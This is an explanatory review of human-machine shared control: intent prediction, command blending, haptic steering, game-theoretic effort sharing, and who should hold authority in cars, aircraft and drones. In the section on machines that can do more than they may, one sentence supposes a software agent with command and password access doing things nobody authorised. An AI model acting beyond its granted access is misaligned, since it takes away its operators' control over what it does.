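The simplest method picks the object closest to the hand, but it ignores where the hand came from. A better method works out how far the person has gone out of their way if a given object is the goal:

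detour = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to the object − lowest cost from the start to the object

The cost can simply be the length of the path. Each object's probability is proportional to e^(−detour) times its prior probability. In the invented example below, the two objects start out equally likely.

| | Cup | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the path so far | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lowest cost from here | 2.0 | 3.2 |
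| Lowest cost from the start | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Detour | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 31% | 69% |

The hand's path so far would be a roundabout way to reach the cup but is nearly direct for the bottle, so the bottle is the better guess. The simple method picks the cup because it is closer. In Dragan and Srinivasa's data, the method that used the path identified the right object for a significantly larger share of each movement.

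The method can still predict the wrong object when one object stands behind another. Both are equally likely while the hand moves straight towards them, and then a small deviation shifts the prediction to the farther one. The method also assumes that people move efficiently, but some users moved the arm one joint at a time.

#### How much help to give

Once the robot has a likely goal, it plans its own movement there and sets α according to its confidence. One measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm from the object and 0.75 at 10 cm.

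Dragan and Srinivasa compared two rules for turning confidence into the weight α. The timid rule raised α as confidence grew but never gave the robot full control, while the aggressive rule gave it full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Eight students tried both rules, using arm movements to make the robot grasp one of two objects. In half the tasks, the researchers told the robot which object was correct. In the other half, it started with the wrong object and switched only when the student's arm position came closer to the correct one.

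Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot started with the wrong object. The aggressive rule was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but on hard tasks where the robot was right, every student was faster with it. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive rule saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This estimate is rough because it comes from eight people and from tasks in which the robot either had the right goal from the start or began with the wrong one.

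Speed explained much, but not all, of the students' preferences. Some chose the timid rule even when it was slightly slower because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without noticing that they had lost control, and thought it was doing just what they intended. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

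A blend can also stop the arm, for instance if the two commands are equal and opposite and α is 0.5. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the person can always get it moving again, unless the machine cancels out every possible input. The proof doesn't guarantee that the arm will move in a safe direction.

### Two safe commands and one collision

Suppose a robot is approaching a post and must pass at least 0.6 m to one side of its centre. The human steers to pass 1 m to the left and the machine 1 m to the right. With equal weights, the robot drives straight into the post. It hits the post at any α between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range it gets past, but only because one partner has nearly all the control.

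Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, shows that this is a general fault of averaging. His proof first identifies when blending works. If the operator and the machine each have one preferred path, with some room for variation around it, the weighted average is the best compromise. The machine's weight is then

α = γ ÷ (s + γ)

where s is the variance of the machine's planned path and γ is how much disagreement with the operator the design tolerates. With s at 0.3 and γ at 0.1, α is 0.25. The more freely the machine's path can vary, the more weight the human gets.

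But if either partner has several good paths, the best compromise is generally no longer an average, because a path between two good ones may be bad, as with the post.

#### Choosing a route they can agree on

Trautman's alternative keeps all the possible routes and searches for the most probable combination of what the operator, the machine and everything around them will do. It favours combinations in which the operator and machine stay close together.

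In the example of the post, suppose the machine gives the route on the right a probability of 0.6 and another route, 0.9 m to the left, a probability of 0.4. The operator is still heading 1 m to the left. With suitable values for the variances, each route's score is its probability multiplied by e^(−d²), where d is its distance in metres from the operator's path. The right-hand route scores 0.6 × e^(−4) = 0.011 and the left-hand route scores 0.4 × e^(−0.01) = 0.396. Although the left-hand route is a third less probable, it scores 36 times higher because it is much closer to the operator's path, so the robot passes safely on the side the operator chose.

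Three possible intentions for the human and four routes for the machine make 12 pairs to consider, and the number can grow quickly as options are added. Trautman (2017), in *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, reports that most pairs have negligible weight. The number of pairs the calculation needs to keep is therefore only the number of options held by the partner with fewer, which would be three here.

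#### Should a team never do worse than its members?

In *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming*, Trautman (2017) claims that human-machine teams often do worse than either partner would alone. He says this can happen even if the machine performs perfectly and knows exactly what the human intends, because the problem is how the design combines their decisions. He therefore requires a team to perform no worse than either member alone, however complex the surroundings or unreliable the partners.

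This is a sensible aim for average performance, but no design could achieve it in every case. Suppose the human wants to go left, the machine plans to go right, only one side is safe, and the system has no way to tell which. Any rule will sometimes choose the wrong side, and then the team does worse than the partner who was right.

The evidence is also weaker than the claim implies. Trautman's 2015 paper reports no experiments, and he acknowledges that this leaves the approach's viability in question. He later cites a threefold improvement in safety and efficiency for robots using a similar method in real crowds, but those robots had no human operator. He proves that the method is optimal for a given model of the human, the machine and their surroundings. If the model of the human is poor, the most probable combination may not be a good one.

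#### Replies to the argument

A collision guard added to blending ignores any human command it classifies as unsafe, so it can reject a good one. Trautman (2016) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*. A robot faces a crowd waiting for a lift, with a service lift for robots beyond it. The operator hears the bell and knows that the crowd is about to clear, so he steers straight ahead. The guard classifies this as unsafe and sends the robot to the edge of the hallway, where it gets caught among the people entering the lift. Trautman's method keeps a low-probability route through the crowd as an option and takes it when the operator heads that way.

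The example depends on the operator being right. If he had misheard the bell, the guard would have kept the robot away from people who weren't going to move. The underlying problem is that the robot can't interpret the bell, and a steering command is a poor way to convey what it means. Fong's robot could have asked whether the way ahead was about to clear.

A guard that checks the blended command, instead of the human's, would prevent the collision with the post. But if the guard can only stop the robot, the robot stays put while the human and the machine keep steering toward different sides. Trautman calls this an unnecessary deadlock, since each of them has a safe way around the post.

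Another reply is to give one partner full control at a time, so that the robot never follows an average of their commands. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) distinguishes this switching from direct blending and from methods that compute the command by solving an optimisation problem. It agrees with Trautman that a blended action can be worse than either partner's own, and adds that tuning a weighting rule for different users and tasks is tedious.

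Switching has its own dangers. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from his phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If touching the wheel gives him full control, the car follows the jerk. A more cautious design lets the machine step in only when its action has a higher expected value than the human's across all the goals the human might have. This design leaves competent people alone most of the time, but it depends on the machine's estimates of those values.

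A designer could have the machine infer the operator's route as well as his goal. If the machine predicts that the operator will pass the post on the left, it can plan a path on the left, and averaging that plan with the operator's input is then probably safe. Trautman objects that this counts the operator's input twice, once in the machine's plan and again in the average. He is right, but this mostly gives the operator more influence than the designer intended, which is much less serious than hitting the post.

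According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), weights based on confidence generally perform better than simpler blends because they account for uncertainty about what the user wants. But the paper notes that many probabilistic methods still represent the user's intention as a single peak centred on the current input. These methods can't represent an operator who might want either of two things.

The same problem could affect newer robots. Engineers now also blend human commands with those of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A few corrections from a person can get the robot through a situation unlike those in its training, and the model can then finish the task alone. But if the model steers right while the person steers left, a fixed weight will still average their commands.

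### Commands from many sources

In *Collaborative control of robot motion*, Goldberg and Chen (2001) use the term "collaborative control" for the control of a robot that takes commands from many sources at once, which can be human operators, sensors or control programs. Goldberg and Chen found that performance remained robust when a sizeable fraction of the sources malfunctioned.

Averaging commands can work even when some sources are faulty, but it might fail if the faulty sources err in the same direction. Suppose a robot follows the average of commands from ten sources, and the seven working ones all command 1 m/s straight ahead. If the three faulty sources command 1 m/s in random directions, their errors partly cancel out. The average command is then about 0.7 m/s forwards and typically about 10° off course, so the robot slows down but stays roughly on its path. If all three command 1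 m/s to the left, their errors add up and the robot veers 23° to the left.

The system can avoid this by using the median, the middle value when the commands are in order. The median forward speed is 1 m/s and the median sideways speed is zero, so the three faulty sources have no effect, even though they agree with each other. The median works as long as more than half the sources are right.

Neither method helps much with one human and one machine. The median of two commands is the same as their average, and there is no majority to show which partner is at fault. A third source would help with the post, because if two sources choose left and one chooses right, the median is left. If the designer adds a fourth source that chooses right, the median is straight ahead again.

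### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending by confidence gives little help early in a task, before the machine has identified the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) points out that a machine can often be useful even then. If a person is moving a fork towards a plate with three pieces of food, the robot can lower the fork and turn it the right way before it has identified which piece the person wants.

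Their method treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the person's goal. Solving such a model exactly is impractical for a robot arm, so they use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. For each possible movement, the robot works out what the rest of the task would cost if it knew the goal, then averages over the goals according to their probabilities:

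expected cost of a movement = Σ P(goal) × cost of that movement and the best continuation for that goal

The following example, with invented costs, has two pieces of food, one ahead on the left and one ahead on the right.

| Robot's movement | Cost if the goal is left | Cost if the goal is right | Average at 50% left | Average at 80% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Forwards | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
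| Left | 7 | 11 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Right | 11 | 7 | 9.0 | 10.2 |

When the goals are equally likely, a robot that waits until it is confident about the goal does nothing. A robot using hindsight optimisation moves forwards, which helps with either goal, and turns left once the probability of the left-hand piece is above 75%. It also chooses its movement after observing the person's, so it accounts for their combined effect, whereas blending averages the two decisions without checking the result.

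Javdani and colleagues have the robot update its prediction of the person's goal only from the person's joystick input. This keeps it from treating its own movements as evidence of what the person wants. If the prediction used the arm's actual path, the robot could push the arm towards the cup and then assign a higher probability to the cup being the person's goal.

The approximation assumes that the robot will learn the goal at the next step. A robot using this method never asks questions, because under that assumption the answers would add nothing. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the person at the joystick supplies information all the time, and they cite earlier work suggesting that people find constant questions frustrating. The method would suit Fong's operator less well, since he may be attending to another robot and supplying no information.

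#### Picking up objects

In the first of two experiments on remote control, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person used both hindsight optimisation and Dragan and Srinivasa's blending, and about half started with each method. Hindsight optimisation was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021).

People nevertheless felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), which was not significantly different from neutral. One participant said they were a little faster with hindsight optimisation but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) had already reported mixed ratings for the same reason, probably from the same experiment.

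The joystick records help explain the split. A participant who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, while people who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements. Hindsight optimisation assumes that people steer as if the robot weren't helping, which was apparently wrong in both cases.

#### Picking up food

The second experiment used a harder task on a commercial assistive arm. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so the user had to press a button to switch between three modes. Twenty-three able-bodied people tried to position a fork above a piece of food, and the analysis included 22 of them. The experiment compared four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy.

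Hindsight optimisation was significantly faster than blending and direct control, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Blending made little difference because it assisted for only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level it needed to start. People also succeeded more often with hindsight optimisation than with direct control (p = 0.021) or blending (p = 0.0498), though the difference from blending was barely significant. This time users preferred hindsight optimisation to blending.

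Full autonomy was fastest, but that comparison is unfair because the autonomous robot chose the piece of food itself. Its speed isn't much help to someone who wants to decide what to eat if the robot serves the wrong food.

The two experiments suggest that people will give up some control when a task is tedious and want to keep it when they can manage well enough themselves. This fits what Dragan and Srinivasa found with hard and easy tasks. But none of the participants in the second experiment depended on a robot arm to eat. Someone who uses one at every meal might value speed more, or might care more about control because they have little elsewhere.

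### Feeling the partner's push

In all these systems, a computer combines the commands before anything moves. In haptic shared control, the human and the machine instead push on the same wheel or stick, and each can sense the other's force. De Winter and colleagues gave a guiding steering wheel as their example of shared control. If the driver applies 3 newton-metres to the left and the system applies 2 to the right, the wheel turns left with a net torque of 1 newton-metre. The driver feels the resistance and can give way or push harder.

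The same device can therefore carry both a command and a message about it. Groten (2011), in *Haptic Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied whether people use force in this way. She had pairs of people do a tracking task together, either with only visual feedback from the partner or with touch feedback as well. She concludes that partners do communicate through touch and can use it to negotiate their intentions. She also measured how much one partner dominated the other and how this changed with different partners.

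Groten recommends that robots behave like human partners so that people can understand them intuitively. This is a reasonable starting point, but her experiments involved pairs of humans. A person who feels another human's push may assume that the partner has seen something, but it isn't clear that people would interpret a motor's push the same way.

A machine can also guide a person without pushing them along. *Cobot Architecture* (Peshkin, Colgate and colleagues, 2001) describes collaborative robots, or cobots, that a person handles directly. A cobot can move along only one line at any instant, and it controls the direction of that line to create a smooth, strong "virtual surface". The person can slide a load along this surface but can't push through it, much as they might slide a ruler along the edge of a table.

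With haptic shared control, the car can still hit the post if the driver and the system apply equal forces in opposite directions, because the wheel stays straight. But the driver can feel the disagreement while there may still be time to resolve it. A person using a blended joystick might know only that the robot isn't going where they steered.

When the driver and the steering system disagree, a determined driver can always overpower a motor limited to 2 newton-metres, but may not be able to overpower a stronger one.

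### When each partner minimises its own cost

Both partners' forces add up on a shared wheel, so each partner's best action depends on how hard the other pushes. Game theory can be used to analyse this. Javdani and colleagues cite work by Nikolaidis that treats remote control as a game in which the robot learns how readily the user will change goals in response to its help. They consider this approach more general than their own, but impractical to compute for continuous movements.

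A much simpler game shows how sharing affects effort. Let x be a car's distance from the middle of its lane. The driver contributes u₁ and the machine contributes u₂, and x changes at the rate u₁ + u₂. Each partner wants to minimise its own cost, added up over time:

cost of partner i = ∫ (3x² + uᵢ²) dt

The first term penalises being off-centre and the second penalises the partner's own effort. Each partner corrects the error in proportion to its size, so uᵢ = −kᵢx, where kᵢ is the partner's feedback gain. A higher gain means stronger steering.

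Suppose the machine's gain is k₂. The driver's lowest possible future cost then has the form k₁x². To find k₁, the driver minimises the present cost plus the rate at which the future cost changes:

3x² + u₁² + 2k₁x(u₁ − k₂x)

This is smallest when u₁ = −k₁x, and the minimum must equal zero, which gives

k₁² + 2k₁k₂ − 3 = 0

At a Nash equilibrium, neither partner can reduce its own cost by changing its gain alone. The two partners are identical here, so k₁ = k₂ = k and 3k² = 3, which makes each gain 1. If the driver steers alone, k₂ = 0 and the driver's gain is √3, or about 1.73. If both partners minimise the sum of their costs, then 6 − 2k² = 0 and each gain is again about 1.73.

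The table compares the three cases for a car that starts one unit off-centre.

| | Driver alone | Each minimises its own cost | Both minimise the summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of each active partner | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Combined gain | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| Error left after one second | 18% | 14% | 3% |
| Effort of each active partner (∫u² dt) | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Total cost to both partners | 2.60 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

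When each partner minimises its own cost, each steers 42% less strongly than it would alone, and together they steer only 15% more strongly than one driver. Each partner's cost includes all of its own effort but not the benefit to the other, so each leaves some of the work to the other. Both would be better off if both worked harder, so the low effort in the middle column is not a sign of good teamwork. When they minimise the summed cost, their total effort is the same as that of one driver alone, but the squared error, added up over time, is half as large.

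#### What happens when the help stops

A motor doesn't get tired, so the designer chooses the machine's cost function. If the machine minimises the sum of both costs while the driver minimises only his own, the machine's gain is 1.96 and the driver's is 0.65. The car stays closer to the middle than at the first equilibrium, but the driver does even less.

This matters if the machine suddenly fails. Until the driver adapts, he keeps steering with the gain he had learnt.

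| How the driver was steering before the failure | Driver's gain | Error left after one second without the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.73 | 18% |
| With a machine, each minimising its own cost | 1.00 | 37% |
| With a machine that minimises the summed cost, while he minimises his own | 0.65 | 52% |
| With a machine, both minimising the summed cost | 1.73 | 18% |

The model therefore predicts that a driver used to the machine's help will steer too weakly when that help stops, and that the more the machine was doing, the worse his steering will be. The exception is a driver who steers as hard with the machine as he would alone. A designer can't make a driver do this, but could encourage it by limiting the machine's help to large errors, so that the driver still does the ordinary steering.

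An experimenter could test the prediction in a driving simulator by switching off the guidance without warning and measuring how long the driver takes to recover. The model doesn't predict the recovery time, because it assumes both partners have already settled on their gains.

#### What the model leaves out

The model also assumes that both partners aim for the same place. Its cost function has a single lowest point, in the middle of the lane, so it can't represent a post with a safe route on either side. Trautman criticises the same simplification in blending. A more realistic game would need a cost function with at least two low points.

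To use the model, a machine would have to estimate the driver's gain. Suppose the car is 0.5 units off-centre and returning at a rate of 0.9. Subtracting the machine's own contribution of 0.5 leaves 0.4 from the driver, so his gain is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A machine minimising its own cost function would respond with a gain of 1.11.

If the driver's gain fell to 0.4, the machine's best response would rise to 1.38. But his gain might have fallen because he trusts the machine, because he is looking at his phone, or because he has seen a cyclist and wants to stay off-centre. Under the formula, the machine would steer more strongly in all three cases, which would be dangerous if he were making room for a cyclist.

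## Who should hold authority, and when should it change hands?

A steering system can't always determine whether it should overrule the driver, so designers have to decide in advance whose command takes effect when the two disagree.

Some designers hold that the human should always have final authority. Others would let the machine take over without consent when the human has too little time to act. A third group would give authority to whichever partner is more capable at the moment.

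### The case for each position

The best argument for giving the human final authority is that people can deal with situations designers didn't foresee. NASA's 2025 review of new electric aircraft, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, cites a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. A machine that could only follow procedures would have been little help. However, the sample includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often pilots fail in the same position.

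Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State University, makes a similar argument about ordinary flights. She told a conference that roughly 20% of normal commercial flights have a technical problem, which pilots typically handle as part of their routine work (*Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Aerospace America, 2026).

The human's responsibility for the outcome is another reason to give them the last word. American aviation rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the outcome of a flight, even if it is highly automated or flown remotely. Pritchett points out that a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility. It seems unfair to hold pilots responsible for flights they aren't allowed to control.

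*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses fairness to argue for the opposite conclusion. It says that if a person had almost no time to act, it may be unwise to blame him for an accident just because he had all the authority. It also asks whether a machine that has detected the danger should do nothing because nobody has ordered it to act. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) also argues that a car sometimes needs the authority to take over to protect a driver who has misread the situation.

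The argument for letting authority follow ability is that ability changes, as when a driver gets tired or heavy rain obscures a car camera's view. Any fixed rule will therefore sometimes give authority to the less able partner. Letting authority follow ability is the most attractive position in principle, since it keeps the human in charge whenever they are the more able partner. But the system has to judge both partners' ability while they work, and each transfer of authority can cause misunderstanding.

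### When should a car brake without asking?

Inagaki and Sheridan use probability to compare a machine that warns with a machine that acts. In their first example, the car in front slows down sharply and the driver behind hasn't braked. The computer has to make two judgements: that the situation is unsafe, and that the driver isn't responding. It can then sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. The chances of preventing the accident are

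with a warning: P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

with automatic braking: P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver isn't braking)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer detects 98% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and that drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 97% of these accidents and the warning prevents 68%. Because the response rate can't be above 100%, automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as the warning. The formulas assume that the brakes work when the computer applies them and that errors in the two judgements are independent.

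The computer can also detect a danger that doesn't exist. This is equally likely with both designs, but a needless warning annoys the driver, while needless braking might cause the car behind to hit this one. Inagaki and Sheridan describe this difference but don't quantify it. They also leave out how common real danger is, so a designer can't choose which system to install from their formulas alone.

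#### Adding the costs

A designer can add the missing quantities. Automatic braking is better than a warning if

p × d × (1 − r) × C > (1 − p) × f × c

Here p is the probability that the danger is real when the computer checks a driver who isn't braking, d is the chance of detecting real danger, and r is the share of warnings that drivers respond to in time. The false alarm rate is f, C is the harm from a crash, and c is how much worse needless braking is than a needless warning. The left side is the benefit of preventing crashes that a warning wouldn't, and the right side is the extra harm from false alarms.

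The table uses invented values of 97% for d, 1,000 for C and 20 for c. The last column shows how common real danger must be for automatic braking to be the better choice.

| Warnings that drivers respond to | False alarm rate | Real danger must be more common than about |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 70% | 1% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 500 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 50 |

Automatic braking is easiest to justify when drivers often miss warnings and the computer is rarely wrong. If drivers nearly always respond in time, there is little reason for the computer to take over.

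The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a later warning is harder to act on. An automatic brake can wait longer than a warning system and gather more evidence of danger, because it doesn't have to leave the driver time to react. This is probably the best argument for machine authority in an emergency.

#### Stopping a driver from changing lanes

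In their second example, the driver is about to do something dangerous instead of failing to do something necessary. The computer detects that he wants to change lanes, perhaps because he keeps glancing at the side mirror, and then notices a faster car coming up behind in the next lane. It can respond in three ways:

- A warning tells the driver not to change lanes.
- Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but he can still turn it by pushing harder.
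- Hard protection ignores his steering for a while.

Hard protection prevents the most accidents because it doesn't depend on the driver changing his mind. It also does the most harm when the computer is wrong about the other car, because it blocks a safe lane change that the driver could still make under soft protection by overriding the computer.

The computer is also more likely to be wrong here than in the braking example. It can measure directly whether the driver is pressing the brake, but it has to infer whether the driver intends to change lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that designers can easily reduce false alarms about the traffic. Engineers tend to prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, and no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk.

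One advantage of protection over a warning is that a driver who did not intend to change lanes may never notice the computer silently blocking the wheel, whereas a needless warning would annoy him.

Inagaki and his colleagues tested both examples in a driving simulator. When drivers disregarded the warnings, these prevented accidents less effectively than the machine's own action. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but didn't fully accept hard protection, even though it was safer. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

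This explanation is plausible, but the two systems also differ in other ways. For instance, one works through the brakes and the other through the wheel. The simulated computer also never made a mistake, so the drivers never experienced needless braking or had a safe lane change blocked. Real drivers, who would encounter such errors, would presumably be less tolerant.

Inagaki and Sheridan favour letting the machine take authority and the human take it back, as soft protection does. They note that a strict reading of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic would rule out machine action altogether, since it requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

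### Two aircraft systems that take control

The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter is a successful example of machine authority. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't acted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. One was a trainee who passed out in a hard turn, and the system began pulling the aircraft out of its dive while he was still unconscious.

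This is close to the ideal case in Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so r is zero. The system waits until almost the last moment, when there is little doubt about the danger. A needless pull-up at that point usually does little harm, and the pilot can override the system.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down to stop the aircraft from pitching up too far. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false reading from a single sensor triggered the software, which pushed the nose down again after the pilots had pulled it up.

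The crews formally had final authority because they could switch off the motor that the software was using, but a right to override is of little use to someone who doesn't know what they are overriding. The crews had to work out what was happening while several alarms distracted them and the aircraft moved against their commands. The first crew's manual didn't describe the software.

A false alarm from the software can also do more harm than one from automatic braking. If needless action does as much harm as the accident it is meant to prevent, c rises from 20 to 1,000. With the values in the first row of the table, real danger would then have to be more common than about 1 in 290, instead of 1 in 15,000. Relying on one sensor also made a false alarm more likely than necessary.

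According to Neogi and colleagues, aviation authorities responded to the accidents by asking two standards committees to address how safety assessments account for crews. Specialists know that crews don't always react to a failure as designers expect, but the industry has no well-established standard for checking such assumptions.

### Keeping ability, authority and responsibility consistent

The 737 MAX crews had authority that they weren't able to use. Engineers who worked on HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, proposed conditions that would rule out this kind of arrangement. For any part of a task, they want

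responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should be held responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. Ability includes skill and resources such as time and information. Control here means actually influencing what happens, and it requires both ability and authority. Some engineers also argue that whoever had more control should bear more of the responsibility. If a machine had control, that responsibility would fall to the people behind it, such as its developers.

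The Patriot missile system can fail these conditions. When its operator has too little time to judge a target, his authority to veto the launch is greater than his ability, and holding him fully responsible for a mistake would make him answer for something he couldn't control. A car that does all the driving while the person inside keeps all the responsibility is an even worse case.

These conditions also conflict with the rule that a pilot can't delegate responsibility. If he is responsible for the whole flight, he needs authority over all of it, and therefore the ability to control all of it. No pilot has that ability in an emergency that leaves him half a second to react. The designer can give him more time or the manufacturer can accept some of the responsibility, but a better display alone won't remove the conflict.

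#### Who may change the distribution of control?

HAVEit separates the authority to control the car from the authority to change who controls it. Its cars have three modes, in which the automation does a little, about half or most of the driving. In normal conditions, only the driver may switch modes, though the automation may suggest a change. If a sensor deteriorates, the most automated mode becomes unavailable. The automation may take more control only in an emergency that calls for braking, or when the driver ignores repeated requests to take over.

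Even then, the driver can override the automation, although he may be too slow or too sleepy to do so sensibly. This breaks the project's own conditions, since his authority exceeds his ability. The designers accepted this because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

HAVEit therefore combines all three positions: authority partly follows ability, the machine can take over in an emergency, and the human still has final authority. This is sensible, but it relies on the car correctly detecting that a driver is drowsy or distracted. If the car wrongly classifies a driver as unfit, the driver may lose authority when he needs it.

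#### Machines that can do more than they may

The conditions allow a partner to be capable of more than it has authority to do. An experienced co-pilot, for example, may be able to fly the whole route but have permission to fly only part of it. This is safe as long as the co-pilot respects the limit.

Collaborative control generally assumes that a machine without permission will either stop or ask. If a machine might do neither, the designer has to limit what it is able to do, as well as set rules for what it is allowed to do. The designer of an emergency brake hardly has to consider such limits, because the brake can only slow the car. But a software agent that can run commands and use passwords may be able to do many things that nobody has authorised, including things its developer never thought of.

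### Making sure that somebody has control

When authority changes hands, the driver may misjudge, or the car may wrongly register, which of them has it. Both may then try to steer, and their commands may conflict, or each may leave the steering to the other, so that nobody is steering. The HAVEit engineers consider the second mistake more dangerous, since a driver who notices the car steering against him can usually take over.

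In their solution, the car keeps control until it has evidence that the driver has taken it. The evidence can be his hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a button press that selects a lower level of automation. If he doesn't respond in time, the car stops safely and stays stopped until he takes over. Drivers in the project's tests understood and accepted the requests to take over that the car made when they were drowsy or distracted.

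Hands on the wheel show that the driver is present, but not that he understands the traffic. A driver who has just woken up could pass a hands-on-wheel check before he is able to drive. It is much easier for the car to check whether he has accepted authority than whether he has the ability that should go with it.

People can misunderstand an exchange even when both partners are alert. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, observed a Norwegian military course in which trainees managed up to three drones. The trainees alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks to the drones, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. During these switches, they were sometimes unsure whether a command was an order or a request from an equal, which contributed to delays. The researchers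 recommend that the interface show which role a command comes from. They don't report how often the confusion occurred, so it may have been a minor problem.

### When one partner acts and another is responsible

Often one partner has the authority to do a task while another is responsible for the result, which researchers call an authority-responsibility mismatch. The responsible partner then has to find out what the other is doing, monitor it and perhaps intervene. This work is easy to overlook because a list of who performs which task doesn't include it.

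One example from the NASA review concerns electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Some are hard to control when they slow from forward flight to a hover, so designers have proposed an automatic hover mode. One version would engage by itself below a certain speed. The pilot would no longer have to fly the transition, but might have to check the displays frequently to know what the aircraft was doing and whether to intervene.

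Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, measured the extra work in a simulation of three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. They divided the work into eight functions, such as controlling speed and managing the route. Five plans assigned authority for these functions to the flight crews or the air traffic controller, and five more assigned responsibility. The researchers tested all 25 combinations.

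Only five of the combinations made whichever side performed a function responsible for it as well. At the other extreme, the crews performed all eight functions while the controller was responsible for them, so he had to monitor everything. In the study, an agent's total workload, including monitoring, depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it had authority to do. Taking tasks away from someone may therefore do little to reduce their workload if they remain responsible for those tasks.

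Dividing the work also required more communication. Agents needed the most information from each other when authority was split fairly evenly between air and ground, while an agent that did all the work itself didn't need to request any.

The simulation assumed that everyone acted immediately and without errors, and that the responsible agent checked every action as soon as it happened. Real controllers check only some of what crews do, so the count may overstate the controllers' workload. Assuming no errors also removes the mistakes that monitoring is supposed to catch.

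#### The drone with the weak battery

Pritchett's group at Penn State later studied whether monitoring would catch a fault. As Neogi and colleagues describe it, the group simulated a day of cookie deliveries by drone, with five electric vehicles flying 30 missions. One vehicle had a deteriorating battery and, unless somebody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight. The researchers varied what information each team member had and when monitoring took place.

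No form of monitoring was perfect. How well the team detected the bad battery, and how many false alarms it raised, varied significantly with who had which information and when they checked. Monitoring also required the agents to do more work and exchange more information.

In slides about the review, Neogi and colleagues explain why monitoring across a team can't be perfect. The partner who monitors has different knowledge and information from the partner who acts, and checks at a different time. A battery might look healthy when a supervisor checks it but be too weak an hour later. Whether an alarm is correct also depends on the standard used. A weak-battery alarm is correct if the standard is a healthy drone, but false if the standard is completing the mission and the next trip is short enough.

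Being busy makes the problem worse. People under time pressure are likely to postpone monitoring until it is too late to help, because a late delivery has immediate consequences and a missed check usually doesn't, since most of the time nothing is wrong. Airlines protect against this by making monitoring an explicit crew duty, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need something similar.

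The simulation shows that some of the difficulty comes from how designers distribute the work and information, so better training alone wouldn't remove it. Because all the agents were computer models, the simulation doesn't show how well people would do this job.

#### Are people bad at monitoring?

Pritchett told her audience that people are poor monitors, citing a 1951 report for the National Research Council. Neogi and colleagues interpret the same report more narrowly, as finding that people are poor passive monitors.

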